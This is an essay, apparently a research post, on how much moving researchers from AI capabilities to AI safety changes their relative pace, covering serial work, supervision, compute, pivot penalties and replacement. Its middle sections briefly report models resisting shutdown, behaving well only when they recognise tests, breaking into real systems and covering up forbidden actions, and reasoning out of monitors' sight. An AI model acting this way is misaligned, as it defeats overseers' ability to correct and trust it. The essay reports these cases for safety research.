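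An a_c of 0.2 makes departures from capabilities research matter even less to the relative pace than in the earlier example. If the elasticity of safety research stays at 0.5, moving 100 people from capabilities to safety still raises the relative pace by about 5 percent, but slower capabilities research accounts for only 2 percent of that gain, down from 5 percent. A convert would then have to be at least 98 percent as productive in safety as a newcomer to have the same effect. These figures would change if safety researchers also lacked the chips to test their ideas.

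## What limits safety research?

Safety researchers need chips too, but the best-known arguments that a_s is low are about the nature of the work. According to these arguments, parts of the problem take a fixed number of years however many people join, and newcomers start projects that don't help anyone else's work. These arguments fit theoretical research better than experiments, which now make up most of the field. For experiments, shortages of experienced supervisors, computing power and access to the strongest models probably matter more.

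### Work that takes years however many people join

Serial work consists of research steps that must be done in order, so adding people cannot shorten it much. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. In his example, aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four chunks that each take 25 years from start to finish.

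The table shows when the work ends if four people start on the serial chunks at once, then help with the rest.

| Researchers | Parallel work ends after | Serial work ends after | Everything ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 25 years | 100 years |
| 20 | 50 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| 80 | 15 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| 600 | 5 years | 25 years | 25 years |

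Doubling the staff from 20 to 40 halves the time, but doubling it again doesn't reduce the time further, because everyone else has to wait for the four people on the serial chunks. In this example, a_s is 1 below 40 researchers and 0 above.

The real field has far more than 40 researchers, but the problem may also be much larger than 1,000 person-years. If the parallel work takes P person-years, the serial chunks become the limit once the field has more than 4 + P/25 researchers. A field of 600 has passed that point only if P is below about 15,000. Nobody knows the true value of P, or whether the longest chunk takes 25 years or five.

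Soares used the example to argue against speeding up capabilities. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the 25 years of serial work finish a year before it arrives. If it arrived two years sooner, the serial work would finish a year too late, which would be fatal even if the speedup let researchers complete all 900 years of parallel work.

If serial work limits safety research, delaying dangerous AI helps more than adding safety staff, but departures from capabilities research cause very little delay. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 years away and the serial work needs 25 years. Capabilities research would have to run 4 percent slower. With an a_c of 0.2, about 3,700 of 20,000 capabilities researchers would have to leave without being replaced. If 100 left, the delay would be about nine days.

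Soares thinks the study of how existing models behave can mostly be done in parallel, since many people can make observations at once. Finding the right concepts is the serial part. As he reads the history of mathematics and physics, fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas until a generation trained in those ideas can replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, no amount of hiring will complete them in five years.

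His examples, such as Einstein's general relativity, come from the kinds of science that are hardest to speed up by having people work in parallel. Engineers have often moved much faster when governments gave them more people and money, as in wartime. Capabilities researchers also built today's models without first spending decades on a theory of intelligence. This is only partly reassuring, because people can build a working system without understanding it well enough to make it safe.

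### Separate visions and a central bottleneck

Soares also argues that leading alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish in a quarter of the time, because each new leader tends to take a new direction. He thinks, for example, that the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's pioneers, do not advance each other. Assistants and good support might make one leader twice as fast. Soares tried several ways of getting leading researchers to lead work in the same direction, but none succeeded. In his simplest model, every approach succeeds after exactly 30 years, so the first person to start finishes first and the others do not bring the solution any sooner.

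He grants that real approaches would take different lengths of time, and this weakens the argument considerably. If each approach takes 30 years on average, the times vary independently, and one success is enough, the expected wait for the first success depends on how much the times vary.

| Standard deviation of the time an approach takes | Wait with 5 leaders | Wait with 10 leaders | Implied elasticity |
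|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 30 years | 0 |
| 7 years | 22 years | 19 years | 0.2 |
| 16 years | 13 years | 9 years | 0.5 |
| 30 years | 6 years | 3 years | 1 |

(The figures assume that the times follow a Weibull distribution, a common choice for waiting times.) Leaders who never help each other can still speed up the field, because each one adds a chance of quick success. If most approaches never work, extra attempts raise the chance that at least one does. With a 5 percent chance each, ten independent attempts give a 40 percent chance of at least one success, and twenty give 64 percent. The gain is smaller if all the approaches share a mistaken assumption, and it disappears if nobody can tell which one succeeded.

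John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, argues that additional work on other problems is wasted until someone solves the field's central bottleneck, just as widening a water pipe does not increase the flow unless one widens its narrowest stretch. If the bottleneck is, say, knowing how to give a very powerful system any chosen goal, better tests and monitors will not save anyone from a system with the wrong goal. Most newcomers would then add nothing, while a few people working on the bottleneck could add a great deal.

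The same disagreement appeared in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. One commenter complained that whole parts of the field no longer try to solve misalignment. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from marginal work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

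The main question is whether each improvement reduces danger a little, as in Gan's halvings, or danger stays high until someone solves the core problem, as Wentworth argues. Partial measures already catch failures in current models, so Wentworth's argument is more convincing for far more capable systems. That argument is also little help in deciding whom to hire, because researchers disagree about what the bottleneck is.

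### Experiments are easier to divide

Some recent safety work clearly builds on earlier work. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team published the J-lens, a technique for reading which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. Other researchers then released an improved version, the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version, the J++ lens, which adopts the R-lens's improvement and also filters out data that had made the readings less clear. In their tests it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. Kola Ayonrinde led the work during a fellowship, a temporary position for newcomers, and released the code for others to build on.

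Even theorists may find it easier to work together than Soares did. The Alignment Research Center, for example, looks for mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. According to *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director expects it to "grow rapidly over the next few months" while pursuing one core agenda.

Many experiments are also quick. Nanda and colleagues describe an investigation of why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even after researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal workings. Nanda and colleagues add that standard methods often work on new problems that no one has properly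 tried to solve.

Having many easy problems left is a reason to join the field, but it doesn't by itself raise a_s, because easy problems increase everyone's output by the same proportion. They raise λ only if they are separate enough that newcomers can each take one without repeating someone else's work.

### Too few supervisors

A newcomer usually needs an experienced researcher to help choose a problem and notice mistakes. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with such mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that a lack of senior researchers limits what safety organisations can take on, makes them extremely selective, and keeps promising candidates out.

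Applicants are plentiful, but the field couldn't necessarily use all of them. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme, which had about 100 mentors, and made 126 offers, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). The mentors ranked only 189 applicants as people they might take, so 63 of those they ranked didn't get an offer. On that evidence, more places might have allowed the programme to grow by half, or by more if mentors ranked only as many people as they had room for.

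A shortage of supervisors limits how fast the field can grow more than how large it can become, since newcomers eventually supervise others. In a hypothetical field where each senior researcher trains one person a year and each trainee needs four years before supervising anyone, the field could grow by about 35 percent a year. It could not double in a year without lowering the quality of supervision. The shortage also makes experienced researchers who move from capabilities more valuable than beginners, provided they know enough about safety to supervise others.

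### Computing power

The compute budgets that MATS lists alongside stipends in its announcements for summer 2026, autumn 2026 and winter 2027 also give a rough idea of how much computing power safety research needs.

| Cohort | Monthly stipend | Monthly compute budget | Stipend as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 | 56% |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | 38% |
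| Winter 2027, technical tracks | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | 29% |

The summer amounts are a third of the twelve-week totals. Within a year the compute budget went from less than the stipend to as much as two and a half times the stipend. The spending method used above for capabilities research, with λ at 0.75, would give an elasticity for such work of 0.42 in the first cohort and 0.21 in the last. The true values are probably higher, because the stipend leaves out housing, mentors' time and the higher pay of permanent staff, and because fellows may not use their whole compute budget.

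A funder who pays for compute along with each new researcher avoids much of this problem. If a safety field of 1,000 gains 100 people who must share the existing chips, its pace rises by 2.0 percent, assuming an elasticity of 0.21. If total compute also rises by 10 percent, the gain depends only on λ and is 7.4 percent. Paying for extra compute makes less difference to theoretical work, much of which needs few chips.

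### Access to the strongest models

Safety researchers need some things that money cannot buy, such as access to a model's internals. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic located the internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. No number of researchers could have done this without that access.

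Companies can share methods without sharing their models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool trained to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. When Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the task as a test but its output didn't mention one. Anthropic released the code and versions of the tool trained for popular open models, so outsiders can improve the method.

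Researchers outside the AI laboratories cannot check whether a method still works on the most capable models. The company Goodfire reported that it could interpret most neurons in open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praised the work but noted that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. Adding outside researchers therefore produces more methods, but only a limited number of insiders can test them on the most capable models.

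This limit may be getting tighter. Anyone who can see a model's written reasoning can look for signs of bad intentions in it, as the DeepMind team did with Gemini. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Overseers need more access to a model's internals when it does more of its thinking there.

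### When the direction is wrong

Interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. But Neel Nanda, one of its founders, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that its most ambitious aim, a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, was probably dead. Much of the effort had gone into sparse autoencoders, separate models trained to break a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand.

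Nanda's team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts. The team measured progress by how accurately the recombined parts reproduced the original activity. This score improved, but the team could not tell how much a better score mattered in practice. It learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. For example, the researchers had predicted that a detector built from these parts would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not. The method did help them discover unexpected things inside models, but they concluded that it didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting into it.

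Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in a similar way during 2026 and announced the change that December. Lindsey explains that the team had mainly pursued a complete account of how neural networks work, and now prioritises research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, but tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs, though not as its main defence. The company also needed people to investigate why its models had broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

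A change of direction like this can matter as much as a lot of hiring. With an elasticity of 0.5, a team must quadruple its staff to double its pace, but it could get the same gain with its existing staff if a new direction made each person's work twice as useful. Nobody has measured how much either team gained. Part of Anthropic's change was a response to problems that earlier models did not have, so the change does not prove that the previous work was a mistake.

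The new direction may also be wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) of Goodfire argues that the field misread the evidence that seemed to show networks were hopelessly tangled. In an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but in models with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent are. If the same holds for the largest language models, the ambitious aim that two leading teams are turning away from may be more realistic than it seemed. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection to the new approach, that researchers who must beat simple methods on practical tasks will keep whatever scores well, even if it explains nothing.

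These disputes make a_s hard to estimate from the field's history. Hundreds of people joined and the main goal still looks distant, which suggests a low elasticity. But the newcomers may also have helped the field learn sooner that a popular method was disappointing. Interpretability researchers now need to avoid all relying on the same method again, since independent attempts raise the chance of success only if they differ.

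### Which work gains most from more people

Extra people probably help most with experiments they can run separately and check quickly, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, investigating particular failures and improving shared tools. If funders also provide compute and supervision, an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.75 is plausible for this work. The elasticity is lower for research on unreleased models, because companies decide who gets access. Extra people help least when they join an existing theoretical project whose next step depends on one person's idea. Someone with a different theoretical approach may help much more, but few such people exist.

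For the field as a whole, with computing power held fixed, 0.3 seems a better guess for a_s than the placeholder of 0.5. With a_c still at 0.2, moving 100 people from capabilities into a safety field of 1,000 would then raise the relative pace by about 3.0 percent. Slower capabilities research would account for only 0.1 percentage points of that increase.

MATS scores its applicants, so it could produce better evidence by comparing the research that those just above and just below a cut-off are doing a few years later. This would be more reliable than its survey of former fellows, which MATS warns is voluntary, skewed towards successful alumni and no substitute for a controlled estimate. But the comparison would measure only how a place affects the person who gets it, and would leave out any mentoring time that person used.

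To measure a_s directly, someone would have to vary the number of researchers while holding their computing power fixed. One suitable task already exists, in which researchers train a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who do not know the goal try to find it. An experimenter could randomly assign people to teams of two, four and eight, give every team the same compute, and time them. If teams of eight finished in half the time teams of two took, the elasticity for that task would be 0.5.

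## How much is lost when a researcher changes field?

Established scientists who move to a distant subject usually produce work with less impact, at least at first. A capabilities researcher who moves into experimental safety research probably loses little, because the two kinds of work share models, code and methods. A strong researcher may even become better than the average safety researcher. The evidence is hard to interpret, though, because most people choose whether to move, and those who expect to do well have more reason to.

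### The pivot penalty

The pivot penalty is the drop in the impact of a researcher's work after they move to an unfamiliar subject. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured it across millions of papers and patents.

Pivot size measures how far a scientist's new paper is from their earlier work, based on the journals cited. The calculation compares the share of references going to each journal in the new paper with the shares in the earlier papers, using cosine similarity to measure how closely they match. Pivot size is 1 minus that similarity. It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of the journals the scientist cited before. A scientist who used to cite two journals equally and now cites only one of them has a pivot size of about 0.29.

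Among papers from 2020, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots reached the top 5 percent for citations in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest pivots, a rate 70 percent lower. Patents show a similar decline, and the penalty has grown over five decades.

People may change subjects because their old work was going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied changes prompted by outside events. COVID-19 drew many researchers into a subject that hardly existed before 2020. Papers on the disease attracted unusual attention, but they too had less impact the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. Impact also fell when scientists moved to new subjects because work they had relied on was retracted.

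Some of the penalty may come from lost recognition, because a new audience may cite a stranger's paper less even if it is just as good. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hill and colleagues found support for the idea that scientists' expertise, reputation and contacts are tied to their old community. An anonymous referee of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The referee also thought the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough.

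### The price of redirecting a scientist

Funders can pay people to change direction, but it is expensive. Myers, in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied calls in which the National Institutes of Health set money aside for particular topics. Scientists could instead compete for ordinary grants on any subject. Myers compared how often they applied to a call with how close it was to their past work and how much money it offered. Of the 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call in the data, about one in 1,800 led to an application.

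It takes a fourfold rise in expected funding to make up for scientists' reluctance to move one standard deviation further from their past work. The abstract of Myers's working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives this increase as $1 million a year. The move is small. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing one against the monkey relative of HIV. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a funding call raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

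These figures measure reluctance to change field, which is different from lost output. A scientist may refuse to move because the new subject is dull, or because the laboratory has just bought a $100,000 instrument that would be useless for the new work. *The Elasticity of Science* also reports that more productive scientists may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

Much of the cost of changing field is avoidable in AI, because capabilities and safety research can use the same chips and people who apply for safety jobs already want to move. To attract capabilities researchers with no interest in safety, a funder would probably have to pay closer to the amounts Myers estimated.

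### Beginners, and scientists under pressure

If lost reputation and contacts were the whole explanation, people at the start of their careers should lose nothing by switching. Xiang and colleagues tested this with 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

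Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower grades. After adjusting for this and other differences, Xiang and colleagues found that an average-sized change of subject reduced the chance of admission by 5.3 percent, or 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15 percent. Once enrolled, students who had made such a change graduated at a rate 10.7 percent lower at any given time. But they published about as much as other students, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the most successful.

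Equal publication records could still hide a loss from switching fields if the university admitted only outsiders whose extra ability, not visible in their grades, made up for it. Having a recommender who had published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, but this result was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 U.S.-based scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After tensions between the two countries rose, those with Chinese collaborators changed topic more and received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the comparison group. Changing topic reduced the loss of funding on average, but it did not protect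 early-career scientists or those of Asian descent, and in the most politically sensitive fields it was associated with even larger losses.

Larger changes of topic were also associated with fewer citations, as the pivot penalty would predict. These scientists had less freedom than most to wait for an attractive opportunity, so they are a better guide to forced moves than to voluntary ones. But they had also lost money, so we can't attribute the whole fall in citations to unfamiliar subjects.

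### Movers whose impact rose

*Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021) found the opposite pattern among physicists. It compared the first eight and last eight papers of 14,726 physicists, using the subject codes that physics journals assign to measure how much each person's subjects had changed. The greater the change, the more likely the later papers were to draw more citations than the early ones. This held after adjusting for how heavily each field cites its papers. Changing direction made no difference to how fast people published.

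But Yu and colleagues included only authors with at least 16 papers, so their data would often miss someone who moved, struggled and stopped publishing. They warn about this survivor bias. Their data also suggest that most large changes happened gradually over a career, while a capabilities researcher who takes a safety job may change subject in a week.

The closest case to AI safety comes from machine learning. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat older methods at recognising images by a wide margin, and deep learning soon took over the field. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in the decade before AlexNet. They compared the text of each researcher's new and old papers on a scale from 0 to 100.

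After 2012, researchers whose new work was 10 points less similar to their old work published about 0.28 fewer papers a year at the conferences studied, but ranked about 1.8 percentile points higher for citations. The citation advantage was near zero until 2015 and then grew, so early movers waited years for it. About a fifth of the advantage came from moving to more popular topics.

When Bao and colleagues multiplied each researcher's number of papers by their average citation rank, those who stayed close to their old work scored higher. But the researchers who moved furthest had the best chance of reaching the top 10 percent for impact. That chance is the better guide if safety mostly needs a few important results, while the combined score is better if it needs a large amount of sound work.

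### How selection can produce either pattern

Suppose changing field would raise output by 20 percent for half of all researchers and cut it by 60 percent for the other half. The average researcher would lose 20 percent by moving. But if people can tell which half they belong to, only the first half will move, and a study of movers will find a 20 percent gain. Bao and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, since the researchers who moved furthest may have been those whose skills best suited deep learning.

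Selection can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose some researchers' old subject is yielding fewer results, so that their output will fall by 30 percent if they stay and by 20 percent if they leave. Moving gives them 14 percent more output than staying would, but comparing their output with their own past makes the move look like a 20 percent loss.

Studies that leave out researchers who stop publishing make moving look better than it is. If ten people move, four never publish again and the other six produce 10 percent more than before, a study of active authors will report a 10 percent gain even though the group's total output has fallen by 34 percent. Bao and colleagues checked for this by adding back researchers who had left the conferences and assuming their impact had stayed at its earlier level. The result barely changed, but they could not observe what those people would have achieved.

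| Study | Who moved | Impact after larger moves | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | Scientists and inventors in general | Much lower | Some moved because old work was failing |
| Xiang and colleagues | New doctoral students | About the same | The university chose whom to admit |
| Li and colleagues | Scientists under political pressure | Lower | They had also lost funding |
| Yu and colleagues | Physicists with long careers | Higher | Failed movers are missing |
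| Bao and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | Higher, with fewer papers | Those best suited to the new methods moved furthest |

For AI safety, the right comparison depends on whether researchers choose to move or are reassigned. Someone who spends evenings on a safety project, finds that it goes well and then applies for a job has already tested whether the work suits them. A manager who reassigns a whole team moves people whether or not the new work suits them, and should expect a result closer to the average.

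### How far apart are capabilities and safety?

Experimental work in AI capabilities and AI safety is technically similar. Someone who trains models to write better code can use much the same software to train them not to deceive users. Most safety papers at the leading conferences concern interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, all of which involve running or training models. A move between the two fields would probably count as only a small pivot on Hill and colleagues' measure, because researchers in both cite papers from the same machine learning conferences.

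That measure may miss a difference in the judgement the two fields require. Capabilities researchers often have a clear score to raise, such as the share of programming problems a model solves. Safety researchers must also ask whether a better score makes anyone safer, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team found hard when it spent much of a year on sparse autoencoders. A skilled engineer who moves to safety could therefore raise a score quickly without making anyone safer.

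Years spent managing large training runs help less in theoretical safety research, because a mathematical account of why a neural network behaves as it does may need few experiments. A capabilities researcher with a strong background in mathematics might still adapt quickly.

Language models may be making it easier to learn a new subject. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that 35.5 percent of authors published in a field new to them in 2025, up from 30.4 percent in 2022. The sample is mostly biomedical, and the paper does not claim that language models caused the rise. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) found that American grant proposals written with more help from language models differed no more from the applicants' own recent proposals than those written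 with less help. Neither result shows how well people do after they move.

### The factor q

Let q be a mover's productivity in safety research divided by that of a typical safety researcher. This is q_s in the earlier formula for relative pace.

The pivot penalty measures something else, because it compares movers with their own past. To connect the two, q can be split into two parts:

$$q = k \cdot t$$

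Here k is how productive the person would be in safety if they knew the subject fully, relative to a typical safety researcher, and t is the share of that productivity they keep while some of the subject is still unfamiliar. Someone with a k of 1.5 and a t of 0.7 has a q of 1.05, so they are slightly more productive than a typical safety researcher even after losing 30 percent of their productivity to unfamiliarity.

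There are good reasons to expect k to exceed 1 for many movers. The leading laboratories pay very well and can choose among many applicants. Their researchers have often worked on larger training runs than most safety researchers have. The safety field has also grown so fast that many of its members are still fairly new. But Bao and colleagues found that the most prolific researchers were the least inclined to change direction, so those who move may not be a laboratory's best.

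The ranges below are judgements, since nobody has measured q for AI safety. They apply to ordinary movers after about a year in the field.

| Destination | k | t | q | Middle value of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental safety research | 0.8–1.6 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | 1 |
| Theoretical safety research | 0.8–1.3 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.2–1.0 | 0.5 |

The lowest t for theory comes from Hill and colleagues' data, in which papers from the largest pivots were 30 percent as likely to be highly cited as papers from the smallest. An exceptional researcher could fall far outside either range.

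The value of q also changes as the mover learns. Suppose it starts at 0.4, climbs steadily to 1.2 over the first year and then stays there. Its average is 0.8 over one year, 1.0 over two and 1.16 over ten. If AI may become dangerous within a year or two, learning takes up much of the available time, so people who have already worked alongside safety researchers are worth more than equally able people who have not.

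## When a researcher leaves capabilities work, does someone else take the place?

Someone else usually takes the researcher's place, at least in part. The earlier calculations assumed that nobody does, so they overstate the slowdown in capabilities research. The true slowdown depends on how many suitable people would take the job and what the employer does if it can't find a replacement.

Let v be the share of a departed researcher's contribution that nobody makes up. If an equally good newcomer steps in at once, v is 0. If the work goes undone, v is 1. When m people move from capabilities to safety, the change in relative pace becomes

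$$\Delta \ln R \approx a_s \frac{q\,m}{L_s} + v\,a_c \frac{m}{L_c}$$

### Supply, demand and the vacancy

If plenty of suitable people want the departing researcher's job at the current pay, the employer hires one of them and little changes. If suitable people are scarce, employers compete for the researchers who remain, and pay rises. Higher pay draws some new people into the field and leads employers to drop their least valuable posts. The relative size of these two effects depends on two elasticities. When pay rises by 1 percent, the number of willing researchers rises by e_S percent and the number of posts employers want to fill falls by e_D percent.

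Suppose 100 of 20,000 capabilities researchers leave, and both elasticities are 0.5. Pay then rises by 0.5 percent, which attracts 50 newcomers and leads employers to cut 50 posts. The field ends up 50 people smaller, so v is 0.5. In general,

$$v = \frac{e_D}{e_S + e_D}$$

v can therefore be low either because newcomers respond strongly to pay or because employers will pay whatever it takes to keep every post filled. The formula counts researchers without adjusting for productivity, so less productive replacements raise v above the formula's value. If the 50 newcomers are each 80 percent as productive as the people who left, they replace the work of only 40, and v is 0.6.

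Even if someone new fills the researcher's old job, that doesn't show that v is low. The new person may have come from a rival laboratory, which now has a vacancy. The field stays one person short until someone joins from outside or an employer gives up looking. And a company that already hires every suitable person it can find would have hired the newcomer even if the researcher had stayed.

### How readily new scientists appear

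Sudden increases in government research spending have tested how readily the supply of scientists grows. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared federal research spending with scientists' pay in a large American household survey. Most research spending goes to pay, and the supply of researchers responds weakly to it, so a significant part of any increase raises salaries. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high, which would mean that between a quarter and a third of the estimated effect is higher pay.

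During the American defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 percent relative to the size of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent. If a budget grows by 11 percent while pay grows by 6.2 percent, it buys only about 4.5 percent more physicists' time. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get these rises, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a column about the research. In the Netherlands, when a tax scheme covered a 10 percent larger fraction of companies' research pay, that pay also rose, by about 2 percent, according to Lokshin and Mohnen's *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (2012).

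In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2001), Paul Romer, whose growth model appears above, pointed out that research spending equals the number of scientists multiplied by their pay. If the number is fixed, a subsidy to employers only raises pay. Romer therefore proposed paying universities to train more science graduates and funding new fellowships for graduate students.

One reason for the weak response is that students know little about pay. When an assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, none sent figures on what their graduates earn, whereas seven of ten business schools did. The number of American undergraduate degrees in computer science rose in the mid-1980s but fell back to about its early-1980s level by the mid-1990s, even though personal computers had spread. Foreign students responded more. American universities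 awarded about 6,500 more science and engineering doctorates in 1995 than in 1986, and about 4,500 of the increase went to noncitizens. How easily AI companies can replace researchers who leave may therefore depend partly on visas.

Researchers' moves between fields respond even less to money than their choice of career does. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) follows inventors across 132 fields in American patent applications from 1970 to 2019, and uses stock-market reactions to estimate the value of patents in each field. When that value rose by 1 percent, research effort in the field rose by only 0.14 percent, and by 0.07 percent after 1995. Over ten-year periods, the response was 0.12 to 0.3 percent. The table converts these figures into values of v, using two assumed demand elasticities.

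| Supply elasticity | v if e_D = 0.5 | v if e_D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (inventors, 1996–2019) | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.14 (inventors, all years) | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 (inventors, top of the ten-year range) | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.74 (students choosing an occupation) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 2.27 (electronic circuitry, the most responsive field) | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Most of these values are high, which contradicts the common assumption that anyone who quits is easy to replace. But patent value is only a stand-in for pay, and the last row shows how much fields differ. AI draws on programmers, physicists and mathematicians, so the supply of AI researchers may respond more to pay than the supply in an average field.

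### Who moves when the money changes

Finance offers a comparison, because many economists have worried that its high pay draws the best scientists away from research. Shu (2016), in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?*, tested this with graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Science and engineering graduates with grades one standard deviation higher later obtained 40 percent more patents and were 44 percent less likely to go straight into finance. About 9 percent of graduates did go straight into finance, and they were mostly not the people best prepared to invent things.

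The financial crisis of 2008–09 then removed many finance jobs. Students in their first year at its peak were more likely than earlier classes to major in science or engineering, but the crisis changed the choices of only 3 to 4 percent of them, and these students had entered with below-average academic records. Students further into their degrees did not switch fields. Later switches were also rare, as nearly 90 percent of graduates who started in science or engineering were still there at least six years later.

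So the people who respond to money seem to be young and somewhat weaker than average. If AI is similar, higher pay will eventually fill many ordinary vacancies, but it won't quickly produce another leading researcher. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies want the same specialised skills as academic science, while finance often rewards more general ones.

### Why researchers drift back to the larger field

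Even if nobody takes a departed researcher's place at once, profit may draw the next generation into the same work. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled this for clean and dirty energy. In their model a fixed number of scientists choose each period whether to improve clean or dirty machines. A scientist who succeeds makes one machine better by a fixed percentage and earns the profit from it for one period. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty, is

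$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} = \frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d} \times \left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \times \frac{M_c}{M_d} \times \frac{A_c}{A_d}$$

Here η is the chance of success, p the price of each kind of energy, M the number of workers using each kind of machine, A the level each technology has reached, and α the weight of machines in production.

The last fraction favours the more advanced technology, because a 10 percent improvement to a good machine is worth more than the same improvement to a poor one. The number of workers matters because a better machine earns more when more people use it. The price favours the backward technology, which produces less, so its output is scarcer and sells for more. If clean and dirty energy are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution σ above 1, the net effect favours the advanced technology. Dirty technology starts ahead, so all the scientists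 work on it, its lead grows, and clean research becomes less attractive every year.

A subsidy can reverse this. Suppose, for example, that σ = 3, α = 1/3, and whichever technology has all the scientists improves by 10 percent a year.

| Clean technology's starting level, relative to dirty | Profit from clean research, relative to dirty | Subsidy needed at the start | Years of subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
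| One half | 38% | 160% of profit | 8 |
| One quarter | 15% | 555% of profit | 15 |

Once clean technology is slightly ahead, it is more profitable, so scientists keep working on it without the subsidy. Delay matters a lot, because about seven more years of dirty research would move the world from the first row to the second.

With these numbers, moving the scientists to clean research for good prevents the disaster only if σ is at least 1.5. Below that, dirty energy use keeps rising as the economy grows, even after all research is clean, and only permanent intervention helps. If σ is below 1, the two kinds of energy are complements and scientists move towards the less advanced technology on their own, so a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on where they work.

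More capable AI systems could make some safety research more profitable, because a customer such as a bank may refuse to use a capable AI agent that it can't yet trust. Safety and capability would then be complements, rather than rival products like solar power and coal. But customers pay mainly for protection against failures they expect to suffer themselves, and much less for protection against a rare catastrophe that would harm everyone. After a subsidy ended, researchers working on catastrophic risks would probably still have a financial incentive to return to capabilities work. However, the scientists in the model care only about profit, and some people switch to safety out of conviction.

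### Which AI researchers are hard to replace

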